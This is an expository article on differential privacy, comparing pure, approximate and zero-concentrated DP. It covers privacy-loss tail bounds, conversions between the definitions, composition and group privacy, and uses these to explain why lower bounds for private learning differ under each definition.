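# Why approximate and zero-concentrated differential privacy give different lower bounds for private learning

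## Private learning and the two parts of its error

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that use personal data. An algorithm that meets it behaves almost the same way no matter what any one person's record contains, so its output reveals little about that person. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all adopted it. The protection reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on which of several versions of the condition an algorithm has to meet.

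Exact answers can reveal private information even when they look harmless. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) describe a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000. Adding random noise to both averages would make this calculation inexact, which is why every useful private algorithm is randomized.

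### Neighbouring datasets and pure differential privacy

A dataset is a list of n records, one per person. Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one person's record. This definition suits learning theory, where n is fixed and public. Some authors, including Fioretto and colleagues, instead call two datasets neighbouring if one is the other with an extra record. A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a number, a table or a trained model.

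A mechanism M satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, or ε-DP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so changing one record cannot raise or lower the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that is a change of at most about 10 per cent. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, and as ε tends to infinity the condition stops restricting the output.

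The oldest example is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined, as a way to survey people on embarrassing questions. In a common version, each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully; on heads they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person therefore reports yes with probability 3/4 if their true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for a reported "no", so the procedure satisfies ε-DP with ε = ln 3, about 1.1 (*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy*, 2023). The surveyor can still estimate the share p of the population whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of reported yeses is q = 1/4 + p/2, which gives p = 2q − 1/2.

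With 10,000 respondents and p near one half, sampling alone produces a typical error of half a percentage point, and randomised response doubles it to a full point. If the respondents instead trust a curator with their true answers, the curator can compute the exact share of yeses, which one person can change by at most 1/n, and add a single draw of noise from the Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1/(nε). This also satisfies ε-DP, and at the same ε = ln 3 the typical noise is about 0.013 of a percentage point. Most of the error that randomised response adds is therefore not required by ε-DP. To find how much error ε-DP does require, one has to know how accurate the best possible mechanism is.

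### Excess risk, and bounds from above and below

In a learning problem, the n records are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and the learner uses them to choose a model from an allowed set. The excess risk is the expected loss of the chosen model on new data from that distribution, minus the expected loss of the best model in the set. Both the sample and the mechanism are random, so theorists usually average the excess risk over both. The number of parameters that describe a model is d, and estimating a single proportion, one of the smallest learning problems, has d = 1. Theorists can also fix a target error and ask for the sample complexity, which *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) defines as the smallest n for which some algorithm, however slow, is both private and accurate.

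An upper bound on the error comes from an algorithm and a proof that its error never exceeds some amount. A lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover algorithms nobody has thought of yet. The standard form is the minimax lower bound, a number that no private mechanism's error can go below on the distribution where that mechanism does worst. Private learning can still do far better on easy distributions. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (Kamath and Ullman, 2020) points out that the learner has to be accurate only on average over samples from the distribution, but has to protect every dataset, including those that would almost never turn up.

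Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval (2022), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints*, work out a small lower bound for the yes-or-no survey. Imagine two populations. In one, half the people would say yes; in the other, the share is larger by a gap g. Draw a sample from each with the same random numbers, so that the two samples disagree on only about ng people. Under ε-DP each changed record shifts the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so ng changed records shift it by at most about e^(ngε). With g = 1/(nε) that factor is just e. The mechanism then treats the two populations so similarly that, for at least one of them, its estimate is off by g/2 or more a good part of the time. Averaging over the two cases gives a worst-case expected squared error of at least 1/(8e·(nε)²) whenever n ≥ 2/ε. (Lalanne and colleagues print the bound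 without the e, a slip in the last step that affects only the constant.)

The curator's Laplace noise has squared error 2/(nε)², which differs from this by a factor of about 43 but depends on n and ε in the same way. Theorists usually ignore constant factors. A quantity is O(g) if it is at most a constant times g, Ω(g) if it is at least a constant times g, and Θ(g) if both hold. The noise that ε-DP forces on an estimated proportion is therefore Θ(1/(nε)). A tilde over the letter, as in Õ, means that logarithmic factors have been dropped as well. Dropping them is harmless in most of the literature but risky here, because one of the differences between privacy definitions is a logarithmic factor.

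### A statistical term and a privacy term

The survey has two sources of error. The sample differs from the population, which costs about 1/√n however the curator behaves, and the noise costs about 1/(nε) more. Private learning problems very often split in this way, into a statistical term that would remain without any privacy and a privacy term that the condition adds. With d parameters the usual form is

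excess risk ≈ 1/√n + √d/(nε).

Kamath and Ullman derive the two parts of the error for a simple problem, estimating d averages. Each record is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. The sample average misses the true one by a distance of about √(d/n). One record can move the sample average by a distance of order √d/n, so the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation of order √d/(nε) to each coordinate, which moves the average by a total distance of order d/(nε). Since the noise is independent of the sample and has mean zero, the two expected squared errors add. Dividing the distances by √d, the length of the longest possible record, gives 1/√n and √d/(nε). Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, proved that the same two terms determine the error of learning with convex losses.

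The privacy term falls faster because the two errors respond differently to more data. Sampling errors partly cancel one another, and cancellation of that kind improves only with √n. The influence of any one record on an average falls in proportion to n, and the noise needs only to mask that influence. Setting 1/√n equal to √d/(nε) gives n = d/ε². Below that size the privacy term is the larger, and above it privacy soon costs next to nothing. For a model with d = 10,000 parameters, with constants and logarithms left out, the terms are:

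| Records n | Statistical term | Privacy term, ε = 1 | Privacy term, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

The sample complexity of reaching error α is roughly 1/α² records for the statistical term plus √d/(αε) for the privacy term. Multiplying the privacy term of the error by some factor multiplies the second count by the same factor and does not change the first.

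In some problems, privacy increases the error noticeably at every sample size. Lalanne and colleagues show this for estimating the ends of an unknown interval from data spread uniformly over it. Without privacy, the smallest and largest observations locate the ends with an error of order 1/n, so the statistical term doesn't shrink slowly enough to dominate the privacy term. In other problems, the error can still split into statistical and privacy terms, but with a smaller effective n. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, studies learners judged on their average loss over the worst fraction τ of cases. Only about nτ records carry information about that tail, and each has 1/τ times its usual influence. For estimating a single tail average under ε-DP, the error is of order 1/√(nτ) + 1/(εnτ), so with τ = 0.01, a sample of 100,000 has an effective size of 1,000 in both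 terms.

A lower bound for the sum of the statistical and privacy terms usually combines a separate bound for each. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, builds one hard problem for the statistical term and a different one for the privacy term. The worst-case error is at least the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum.

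### Stronger and weaker definitions

Gaussian noise does not satisfy ε-DP for any ε, because ε-DP limits how much likelier every output can be under one dataset than under its neighbour, and a few very unlikely outputs exceed any such limit. The form √d/(nε) therefore belongs to relaxed definitions, two of which dominate the literature. Approximate differential privacy, written (ε, δ)-DP, keeps the guarantee of ε-DP but lets the probability of any outcome exceed its limit by a small additive amount δ. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, written ρ-zCDP, allows an output to be any number of times likelier under one dataset than under its neighbour, but requires large ratios to become rare as quickly as they do under Gaussian noise.

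Relaxing ε-DP to zCDP reduces the number of records needed to estimate d averages of yes-or-no attributes. The best possible method under ε-DP needs a number of records proportional to d, while Gaussian noise under zCDP needs a number proportional to √d (Bun and Steinke, 2016, *Concentrated Differential Privacy*). At d = 10,000, that is a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants.

Bun and Steinke also showed that every ε-DP mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP for a suitable ρ, and that every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for suitable ε and δ. Pure privacy is thus the strongest of the three definitions and approximate privacy the weakest. A weaker definition admits more mechanisms, and *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) notes that the best achievable worst-case risk "can only decrease when it is taken over more mechanisms".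 An algorithm designed for ε-DP therefore also works under zCDP and approximate DP, with the same error, and a lower bound proved for approximate DP also holds for zCDP and ε-DP. Neither inference works in reverse. For the d averages, the lower bound proportional to d is correct for ε-DP but false for zCDP.

The same rule applies to the statistical term. Algorithms with no privacy condition form the largest class, so any lower bound for them also holds under every definition of privacy, and the 1/√n term stays the same.

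Converting a lower bound from one definition to another requires translating the parameters, and a loose translation can add a factor that has nothing to do with the problem itself. A lower bound converted from a weaker definition is also valid but may be far from tight. Lalanne and colleagues note that lower bounds for approximate DP can be converted into bounds for zCDP, but that arguing directly from zCDP gives better ones. A direct proof can use every restriction that zCDP imposes, including those that approximate DP lacks.

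Both relaxations reduce the privacy term for d averages from order d/(nε) to about √d/(nε), but their privacy terms are not always this similar. How does the privacy term change when ε-DP is relaxed to (ε, δ)-DP, and how does it change when ε-DP is relaxed to ρ-zCDP instead?

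## What the two definitions bound, and how to convert between them

Approximate DP and zCDP both limit the same random quantity, the privacy loss. Take a mechanism M and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, and let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities (or probability densities) of the output y under D and under D′. Run M on D to get an output y. The privacy loss of that output is

Z = log(P(y)/Q(y)),

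where log is the natural logarithm, here and throughout.

An output with Z = 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under D as under D′, so someone who initially thought the two datasets equally likely should now give odds of about 7.4 to 1 on D. A negative Z favours D′, the wrong dataset. Z is random because the mechanism is, and ε-DP requires that Z never exceed ε for any neighbouring pair. Swapping D and D′ gives another neighbouring pair, so Z never falls below −ε either.

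This worst case can be an output that almost never occurs. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example in which a curator releases k statistics, each of which changes by 1 between D and D′, and adds Laplace noise of scale k/ε to each. Each release has a loss of at most ε/k, so the total is at most ε. The total reaches ε only if all k draws of noise fall on the same side, which has probability 2^(−k). For k = 20 and ε = 1, that probability is less than one in a million, and the total loss is usually within a few tenths of zero. A definition that gives less weight to such rare outputs lets the curator add less noise.

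### Approximate DP: a threshold and an allowance

A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Setting δ = 0 in (ε, δ)-DP gives ε-DP. Steinke treats δ as a failure probability of at most about 10⁻⁶, with ε around 1.

To see what this means for Z, look for the set S that comes closest to breaking the inequality. Adding an output y to S raises the left side by P(y) and the right side by e^ε·Q(y), so the worst S contains exactly the outputs with P(y) > e^ε·Q(y), which are the outputs with Z > ε. Each of them contributes an excess of P(y) − e^ε·Q(y), which equals P(y)·(1 − e^(ε−Z)). So M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when

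E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))] ≤ δ

for every neighbouring pair. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, give a proof.

An output whose loss is barely above ε counts almost nothing toward the limit δ, and an output with infinite loss counts its full probability. So (ε, δ)-DP holds whenever P[Z > ε] ≤ δ. Conversely, any output with a loss of at least ε + 0.7 counts at least half its probability, so (ε, δ)-DP implies P[Z ≥ ε + 0.7] ≤ 2δ. Up to these small adjustments, (ε, δ)-DP bounds the probability that Z exceeds one threshold, and how far Z exceeds it hardly matters. A mechanism can have a loss of ε + 5 with probability δ, or an infinite loss with probability δ, and satisfy the same guarantee.

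### zCDP: a limit on every exponential moment

Another way to discount rare outputs is to bound an average. Bounding the plain average of Z doesn't work well, because it is too insensitive to unlikely but disastrous outputs. Steinke notes that a bound small enough to exclude the bad algorithms would exclude all the good ones too. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, gives large losses more weight:

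D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) · log E[e^((α−1)Z)].

Higher orders give more weight to the largest losses. *Averaging risk*, on the blog Ted is writing things, illustrates this with a made-up mechanism whose outputs are at most 150 times likelier under one dataset than under its neighbour. Averaging Z, which is the limit as α approaches 1, gives a typical ratio of about 30. Order 2 gives 68.5 and order 3 gives 90.4. As α tends to infinity, the ratio approaches the maximum of 150, so bounding the divergence of infinite order by ε is the same as ε-DP.

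A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every neighbouring pair and every α above 1. In terms of the privacy loss,

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)ρα) for all α > 1.

Near α = 1 this bounds the average loss by ρ, and at higher orders the bound grows in proportion to α. The definition is called "zero-concentrated" because it requires the loss to stay close to zero, whereas an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum, concentrated differential privacy, required the loss to stay close to its own mean.

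Bounds at all orders together limit how often Z is large. Write t for α − 1. Markov's inequality, applied to e^(tZ), gives

P[Z ≥ λ + ρ] ≤ e^(−t(λ+ρ)) · E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(−t(λ+ρ)) · e^(ρt(t+1)) = e^(ρt² − λt).

This holds for every positive t. The exponent is smallest at t = λ/(2ρ), which leaves

P[Z ≥ λ + ρ] ≤ e^(−λ²/(4ρ)).

Under zero-concentrated differential privacy with ρ = 1/2, the privacy loss is 5 or more with probability at most 4 × 10⁻⁵, 10 or more with probability below 10⁻¹⁹, and infinite with probability 0. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the upper bounds on these three probabilities are nearly equal to one another.

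### Gaussian noise has a normally distributed loss

The linear bound ρα comes from the Gaussian mechanism. Let f be a statistic that one record can move by at most Δ, an amount that theorists call the sensitivity of f. The mechanism releases f(D) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Suppose f differs by m between D and D′, and write the output as f(D) + σx, where x is a standard normal draw. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities gives

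Z = ((σx + m)² − σ²x²)/(2σ²) = m²/(2σ²) + (m/σ)·x.

(If f(D) lies below f(D′), the signs work out the same way with m as the size of the gap.) So Z is itself normal, with mean r = m²/(2σ²) and variance 2r. The exponential moments of such a variable are E[e^(tZ)] = e^(rt(t+1)), and with t = α − 1 the Rényi divergence is exactly rα at every order. The largest possible gap is Δ, so the mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP for

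ρ = Δ²/(2σ²)

and for no smaller value. The condition in the definition of zCDP is therefore that no exponential moment of the loss may exceed the corresponding moment under Gaussian noise.

The same calculation works when f is a list of d numbers, with Δ as the Euclidean distance that one record can move the list. ρ depends on d only through Δ.

Since Z has no upper limit, Gaussian noise fails ε-DP, but it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP along a whole curve of pairs. Chen and colleagues give the exact curve, which in terms of ρ is

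δ(ε) = Φ(√(ρ/2) − ε/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Φ(−√(ρ/2) − ε/√(2ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

A computer cannot draw an exact Gaussian number, and the approximation can leak data. Mironov showed in 2012 that the low-order digits of a carelessly generated noisy answer often reveal the true answer. For counts, Canonne and colleagues replace the continuous noise with a whole-number version and prove that it satisfies ρ-zCDP with the same ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) as the continuous noise.

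### From pure DP to zCDP

Every ε-DP mechanism satisfies (ε²/2)-zCDP, as Bun and Steinke proved. A short argument shows why. Let R = P(y)/Q(y), and draw y from Q instead of P. Then R has mean 1, and under ε-DP it lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The exponential moment that zCDP limits is the average of R^α. Since R^α is a convex function of R, its average is largest when R takes only the two extreme values, which is what happens in randomised response. Working out that case gives

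E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ cosh((α − ½)ε)/cosh(ε/2).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the integral of tanh(s) from s = ε/2 to s = (α − ½)ε. Because tanh(s) ≤ s for s ≥ 0, the integral is at most half the difference between the squares of the two limits, which is α(α − 1)ε²/2. Dividing by α − 1 gives D_α ≤ αε²/2.

The step from tanh(s) to s loses little when ε is small and a lot when it is large. Steinke's later post, *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP*, shows that ε-DP implies ρ-zCDP with ρ = ε·tanh(ε/2), which is exact because binary randomised response attains it. Many ε-DP mechanisms have a smaller ρ. For example, Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, proved a conjecture that Laplace noise satisfying ε-DP has a zCDP parameter of exactly ε + e^(−ε) − 1.

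| ε | General bound ε²/2 | Randomised response, exact | Laplace noise, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 32 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The row for ln 3 describes the yes-or-no survey, where the curator's Laplace noise has the smaller ρ as well as the smaller error.

In all these exact cases, the limit α → 1 determines ρ, so ρ equals the average privacy loss. This doesn't always hold. Harrison and Manurangsi also studied randomised response with k possible answers, where the same limit determines ρ for k up to 6, but not once k is large enough.

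The exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and favours options with high scores, is (ε²/8)-zCDP. This ρ is a quarter of the general bound for ε-DP mechanisms, because the mechanism's privacy loss for any given neighbouring pair lies in an interval of width ε, whereas ε-DP alone allows a width of 2ε.

### From zCDP to approximate DP

The tail bound converts directly into an (ε, δ) guarantee. Set e^(−λ²/(4ρ)) equal to δ, which gives λ = 2√(ρ log(1/δ)). The loss then exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most δ, so every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies

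(ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), δ)-DP for every δ between 0 and 1.

One value of ρ thus implies a family of (ε, δ) guarantees. With ρ = 1/2, the formula gives ε ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε ≈ 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁸ and ε ≈ 7.9 at δ = 10⁻¹².

This standard conversion is slightly wasteful. It charges every output with a loss above ε at its full probability, although an output barely above ε uses up almost none of δ. Canonne and colleagues apply the moment bound to max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) instead. They find the smallest multiple of e^((α−1)Z) that stays above this function everywhere, and obtain

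δ ≤ e^((α−1)(αρ−ε)) · (1 − 1/α)^α/(α − 1)

for any α above 1. The standard argument gives only the exponential factor. Optimising over α lowers the ε for ρ = 1/2 and δ = 10⁻⁸ from 6.57 to 6.09.

This conversion can't be improved much. By the exact curve, Gaussian noise with ρ = 1/2 satisfies (ε, 10⁻⁸)-DP only if ε is at least about 5.78, and any valid conversion has to cover Gaussian noise. The best possible ε is therefore between 5.78 and 6.09.

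Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, identified the optimal conversion for any set of Rényi bounds. They consider an attacker who uses the output to guess between D and D′ and who makes each of the two possible mistakes with some probability. The bound at each order rules out some pairs of error rates, and the optimal rule keeps only the pairs that no order rules out. For every point on the boundary of what remains, they construct a form of randomised response that satisfies all the Rényi bounds and reaches that point. Improving on the rule would take some fact about the mechanism beyond its Rényi divergences. (The attacker's two error rates are also the basis of Gaussian differential privacy, which Chen and colleagues proved equivalent to zCDP up to a factor of 2 in its parameter.)

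These refinements change only the constants. For fixed ρ and small δ, the standard conversion gives an ε that grows like 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), and the exact curve for Gaussian noise has the same leading term.

### Adding up several releases

Most private analyses release more than one output, and training a model with noisy gradients may release thousands. If M₁ and M₂ use independent randomness, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the two probabilities, so the privacy losses add. The exponential moment of a sum of independent variables is the product of their exponential moments, so the zCDP exponents (α−1)ρ₁α and (α−1)ρ₂α add, and the joint release satisfies (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. This also holds when the choice of M₂ depends on the output of M₁.

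For (ε, δ)-DP, the simplest rule adds the parameters: k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ)-DP together satisfy (kε, kδ)-DP. Better bounds exist because the losses of separate releases rarely all come out large together. The zCDP conversions give one such bound quickly. If each of k mechanisms is ε₀-DP, each is also (ε₀²/2)-zCDP, the total is (kε₀²/2)-zCDP, and converting once at the end gives

ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2k log(1/δ)).

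For small ε₀ the second term is the important one, and it grows with √k instead of k.

Composing in zCDP and converting once at the end can give a much smaller ε than converting each release first. Suppose a curator releases 100 statistics, each with Gaussian noise that satisfies 0.001-zCDP. Together they satisfy 0.1-zCDP, which converts to ε ≈ 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. If the curator converts first, each release satisfies (0.272, 10⁻⁸)-DP, and adding the parameters gives ε ≈ 27 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The square-root bound, which treats each release as 0.272-DP apart from a failure with probability 10⁻⁸, gives ε ≈ 20 with δ still about 10⁻⁶. The mechanism and its actual privacy are the same in all three calculations.

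Converting each release to (ε, δ) early introduces a factor of about √log(1/δ) into every release, and bounding the total then introduces another. A single (ε, δ) pair for each release loses the information that much larger losses are much rarer. Analysts who work under approximate DP usually avoid the problem by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss Z across all releases and stating ε and δ only at the end.

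Bun, Dwork and colleagues (2018) contrast the simple, optimal composition rule for concentrated DP with composition under approximate DP. They also point out that when a mechanism has many parts, approximate DP forces the privacy loss of each part to be artificially low to control the total.

Changing several people's records affects privacy loss differently from adding releases. If k records change together, the loss from a single release can grow more than k-fold, and ρ becomes k²ρ.

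### One (ε, δ) guarantee implies nothing about zCDP

Gaussian noise satisfies zCDP but not pure DP, and a very simple mechanism satisfies approximate DP but not zCDP, so zCDP can't be converted back to pure DP, nor approximate DP back to zCDP.

A mechanism that publishes the first person's record with probability δ > 0, and otherwise outputs a blank, satisfies (0, δ)-DP but does not satisfy ρ-zCDP for any finite ρ, even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Let D and D′ differ in that record. A blank is equally likely under both datasets, so its privacy loss Z is zero. The record in D appears with probability δ under D and never under D′, so its loss is infinite. E[max(0, 1 − e^(−Z))] is therefore exactly δ, which gives (0, δ)-DP. But because Z is infinite with positive probability, E[e^((α−1)Z)] is infinite for every α > 1, which rules out zCDP.

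The parameter δ has to be small compared with 1/n because a mechanism that publishes each person's record independently with probability δ also satisfies (0, δ)-DP. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and 300 million people, it publishes three people's records on average.

Sensible mechanisms can fail zCDP for the same reason. Canonne and colleagues discuss binomial noise, where a curator adds the number of heads in N fair coin flips to a count. If the true count is 10 under D and 11 under D′, an output of 10 is possible only under D, when every flip comes up tails. With 40 flips, this has a probability of about 10⁻¹², and its privacy loss is infinite. For large N, the noise is nearly Gaussian and protects people about as well as Gaussian noise does, but its formal guarantee has to be approximate. Hybrid definitions such as approximate zCDP cover these cases by adding an allowance δ to zCDP.

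A partial converse does exist for a mechanism that satisfies an (ε, δ) guarantee at every δ at once. Suppose M satisfies (ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)), δ)-DP for all δ. The earlier bound P[Z ≥ ε + 0.7] ≤ 2δ applies to each of these pairs, and together they give

P[Z ≥ ρ + 0.7 + λ] ≤ 2e^(−λ²/(4ρ)) for every λ ≥ 0.

A tail this thin makes every exponential moment finite, so M satisfies ρ′-zCDP for some ρ′. The record-publishing mechanism does not satisfy the assumption, because no finite ε works for it once the allowance is below its own δ. But the shift of 0.7 and the factor of 2 do not shrink with ρ, so for small ρ the guaranteed ρ′ can be far larger than ρ. Bun and Steinke proved a version with explicit parameters, which is also quite loose when ρ is small.

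When the Rényi divergences between two output distributions are finite, their exact values at all orders, unlike bounds on them, determine δ exactly as a function of ε. The reverse does not hold in general, according to *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used this question to test language models on research-level proofs. The (ε, δ) curve for ε ≥ 0 describes the outputs that are likelier under D, and it omits part of the information about outputs that are likelier under D′. For symmetric noise, such as Gaussian or Laplace noise, the two cases mirror each other, so the (ε, δ) curve also determines the Rényi curve.

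### The matched ρ, and why ε = 1 is not ρ = 1/2

ε-DP implies (ε²/2)-zCDP, and Canonne and colleagues write the zCDP parameter as ½ε² so that its ε is on the same scale as the ε of the other two definitions. This convention is convenient for setting noise levels, because the Gaussian noise then has standard deviation Δ/ε. But it can mislead a reader who compares a budget of ρ = 1/2, which is ε = 1 in this notation, with one of (1, 10⁻⁸).

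The Gaussian mechanism with ρ = 1/2 has σ = Δ, and its privacy loss is normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1. The loss exceeds 1 in about 31 per cent of runs. By the exact privacy curve, the mechanism satisfies (1, δ)-DP only if δ is at least 0.127, more than ten million times the target of 10⁻⁸. The standard conversion gives ε = 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁸.

A fairer comparison starts from the (ε, δ) target and asks for the largest ρ that the standard conversion turns into it. This is the matched ρ. The equation ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)) = ε is quadratic in √ρ, and its positive solution gives

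ρ = (√(ε + log(1/δ)) − √log(1/δ))².

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, log(1/δ) is about 18.42 and the matched ρ is about 0.0132, which is 38 times smaller than 1/2. Gaussian noise at the matched ρ has σ ≈ 6.15Δ, compared with σ = Δ at ρ = 1/2.

| Target ε | ε²/2 | Matched ρ, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Matched ρ, δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00022 | 0.00014 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.0132 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.05 | 0.72 |

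When ε is small compared with log(1/δ), the matched ρ is close to ε²/(4 log(1/δ)). Part of the reduction comes from slack in the standard conversion, and the rest from a real difference between the two guarantees. By the exact curve, Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 5.10Δ, or ρ ≈ 0.019, already satisfies (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP, so the matched ρ requires about 20 per cent more noise than (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP does.

The choice of ρ also determines whether log(1/δ) appears in an error bound. Releasing d averages with Gaussian noise under ρ-zCDP adds error of order √d/(n√ρ). Substituting the matched ρ gives about 2√(d log(1/δ))/(nε), while substituting ρ = ε²/2 gives order √d/(nε), with no δ. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the amount of noise differs.

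The matched ρ also lets lower bounds carry over from approximate DP to zCDP, because every mechanism that satisfies zCDP at that ρ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. The transfer fails at ρ = ε²/2, because some mechanisms that satisfy zCDP at that ρ are far from satisfying (ε, δ)-DP. One example at ε = 1 is Gaussian noise with σ = Δ.

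## Group privacy and packing under zero-concentrated privacy

An accurate mechanism has to give clearly different outputs only on datasets that differ in many records, so a lower bound under zCDP depends on group privacy, the guarantee that the definition implies when k records change at once. Under approximate DP, group privacy guarantees nothing once k reaches about log(1/δ)/ε, as Bun and Steinke point out. Under zCDP, the group privacy bound stays finite for every k up to n, which is why zCDP has strong lower bounds.

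### Changing k records multiplies ρ by k²

Gaussian noise shows what to expect. If one record can move a count by 1, then k records can move it by k. Since ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), replacing Δ by kΔ turns ρ into k²ρ. Bun and Steinke proved that no ρ-zCDP mechanism does worse than this. For any datasets D and D′ that differ in k records, and every α above 1,

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ k²ρα.

The factor of k² in zCDP's group privacy bound is consistent with the factor of k in pure differential privacy. An ε-DP mechanism is kε-DP for groups of k, and ρ is on the scale of ε²/2, so k²ρ corresponds to (kε)²/2.

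The proof goes from D to D′ one record at a time. Simply adding up the divergences of the steps fails, because Rényi divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 2 are an example: the divergence between neighbours is α/2, but between the two ends it is 2α, which is four times as large. Bun and Steinke use a substitute. For any distributions P, R and Q, and any k > 1,

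D_α(P‖Q) ≤ (kα/(kα−1)) · D_{(kα−1)/(k−1)}(P‖R) + D_{kα}(R‖Q).

To derive it, write the exponential moment behind the left side as an average over outputs y drawn from R:

e^((α−1)D_α(P‖Q)) = E[(P(y)/R(y))^α · (R(y)/Q(y))^(α−1)].

Hölder's inequality gives E[UV] ≤ E[U^p]^(1/p) · E[V^q]^(1/q) whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = (kα−1)/(α(k−1)) and q = (kα−1)/(α−1), the two averages on the right are exponential moments for P against R and for R against Q, at the orders in the inequality being derived. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 finishes the derivation.

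Now suppose the group bound holds for k − 1 records. Let D″ be a dataset that differs from D in k − 1 of the k records and from D′ in the one that is left. Between D and D″, the bound at order (kα−1)/(k−1) is

(k−1)²ρ · (kα−1)/(k−1) = (k−1)(kα−1)ρ,

and multiplying by kα/(kα−1) leaves k(k−1)ρα. Between D″ and D′, ordinary zCDP at order kα gives kρα. The sum is k²ρα. For k = 2 and α = 2, for example, the two parts are (4/3)·3ρ = 4ρ and 4ρ, which add up to 8ρ = 2²·ρ·2.

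Bounding the Rényi divergence at order α for k records uses the one-record bound at orders up to kα. zCDP gives a one-record bound at every order, so the induction on k can continue to k = n.

### How much an output can reveal about the data

Let X be a random dataset drawn from any distribution. The mutual information I(X; M(X)) measures, in nats, how much the output M(X) reveals about X. It is zero if the output is independent of the data, and log N if the output identifies which of N equally likely datasets was the input. One bit is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

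Bun and Steinke proved that every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies

I(X; M(X)) ≤ ρn².

The proof uses the average privacy loss, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which ρ-zCDP limits to ρ when one record changes. Mutual information is the average, over datasets x, of the KL divergence from M(x) to the overall output distribution. That overall distribution is itself an average of M(x′) over datasets x′. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence to an average is at most the average of the divergences:

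I(X; M(X)) ≤ E_x E_x′ [KL(M(x)‖M(x′))].

Two datasets of size n differ in at most n records, so group privacy with k = n bounds every term on the right by ρn².

With the matched ρ of 0.0132 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the output computed from a dataset of 100 records can carry at most 132 nats, or about 190 bits, of information about the dataset, regardless of how long the output is or how much information the records contain. Bun and Steinke point out that this limit is good for privacy but bad for usefulness, because it also applies to facts that all the records share and that concern nobody in particular.

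When the records are independent of one another, the limit drops to ρn. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into n parts, where part i is what the output reveals about record i to someone who already knows records 1 to i − 1. With those earlier records fixed, changing record i changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ρ for every value of the later records. Because the records are independent, the later ones have the same distribution whatever record i is, so by convexity averaging over them cannot raise the divergence above ρ. Each of the n parts is therefore at most ρ. For the 100 records above, the limit falls from 190 bits to about 2.

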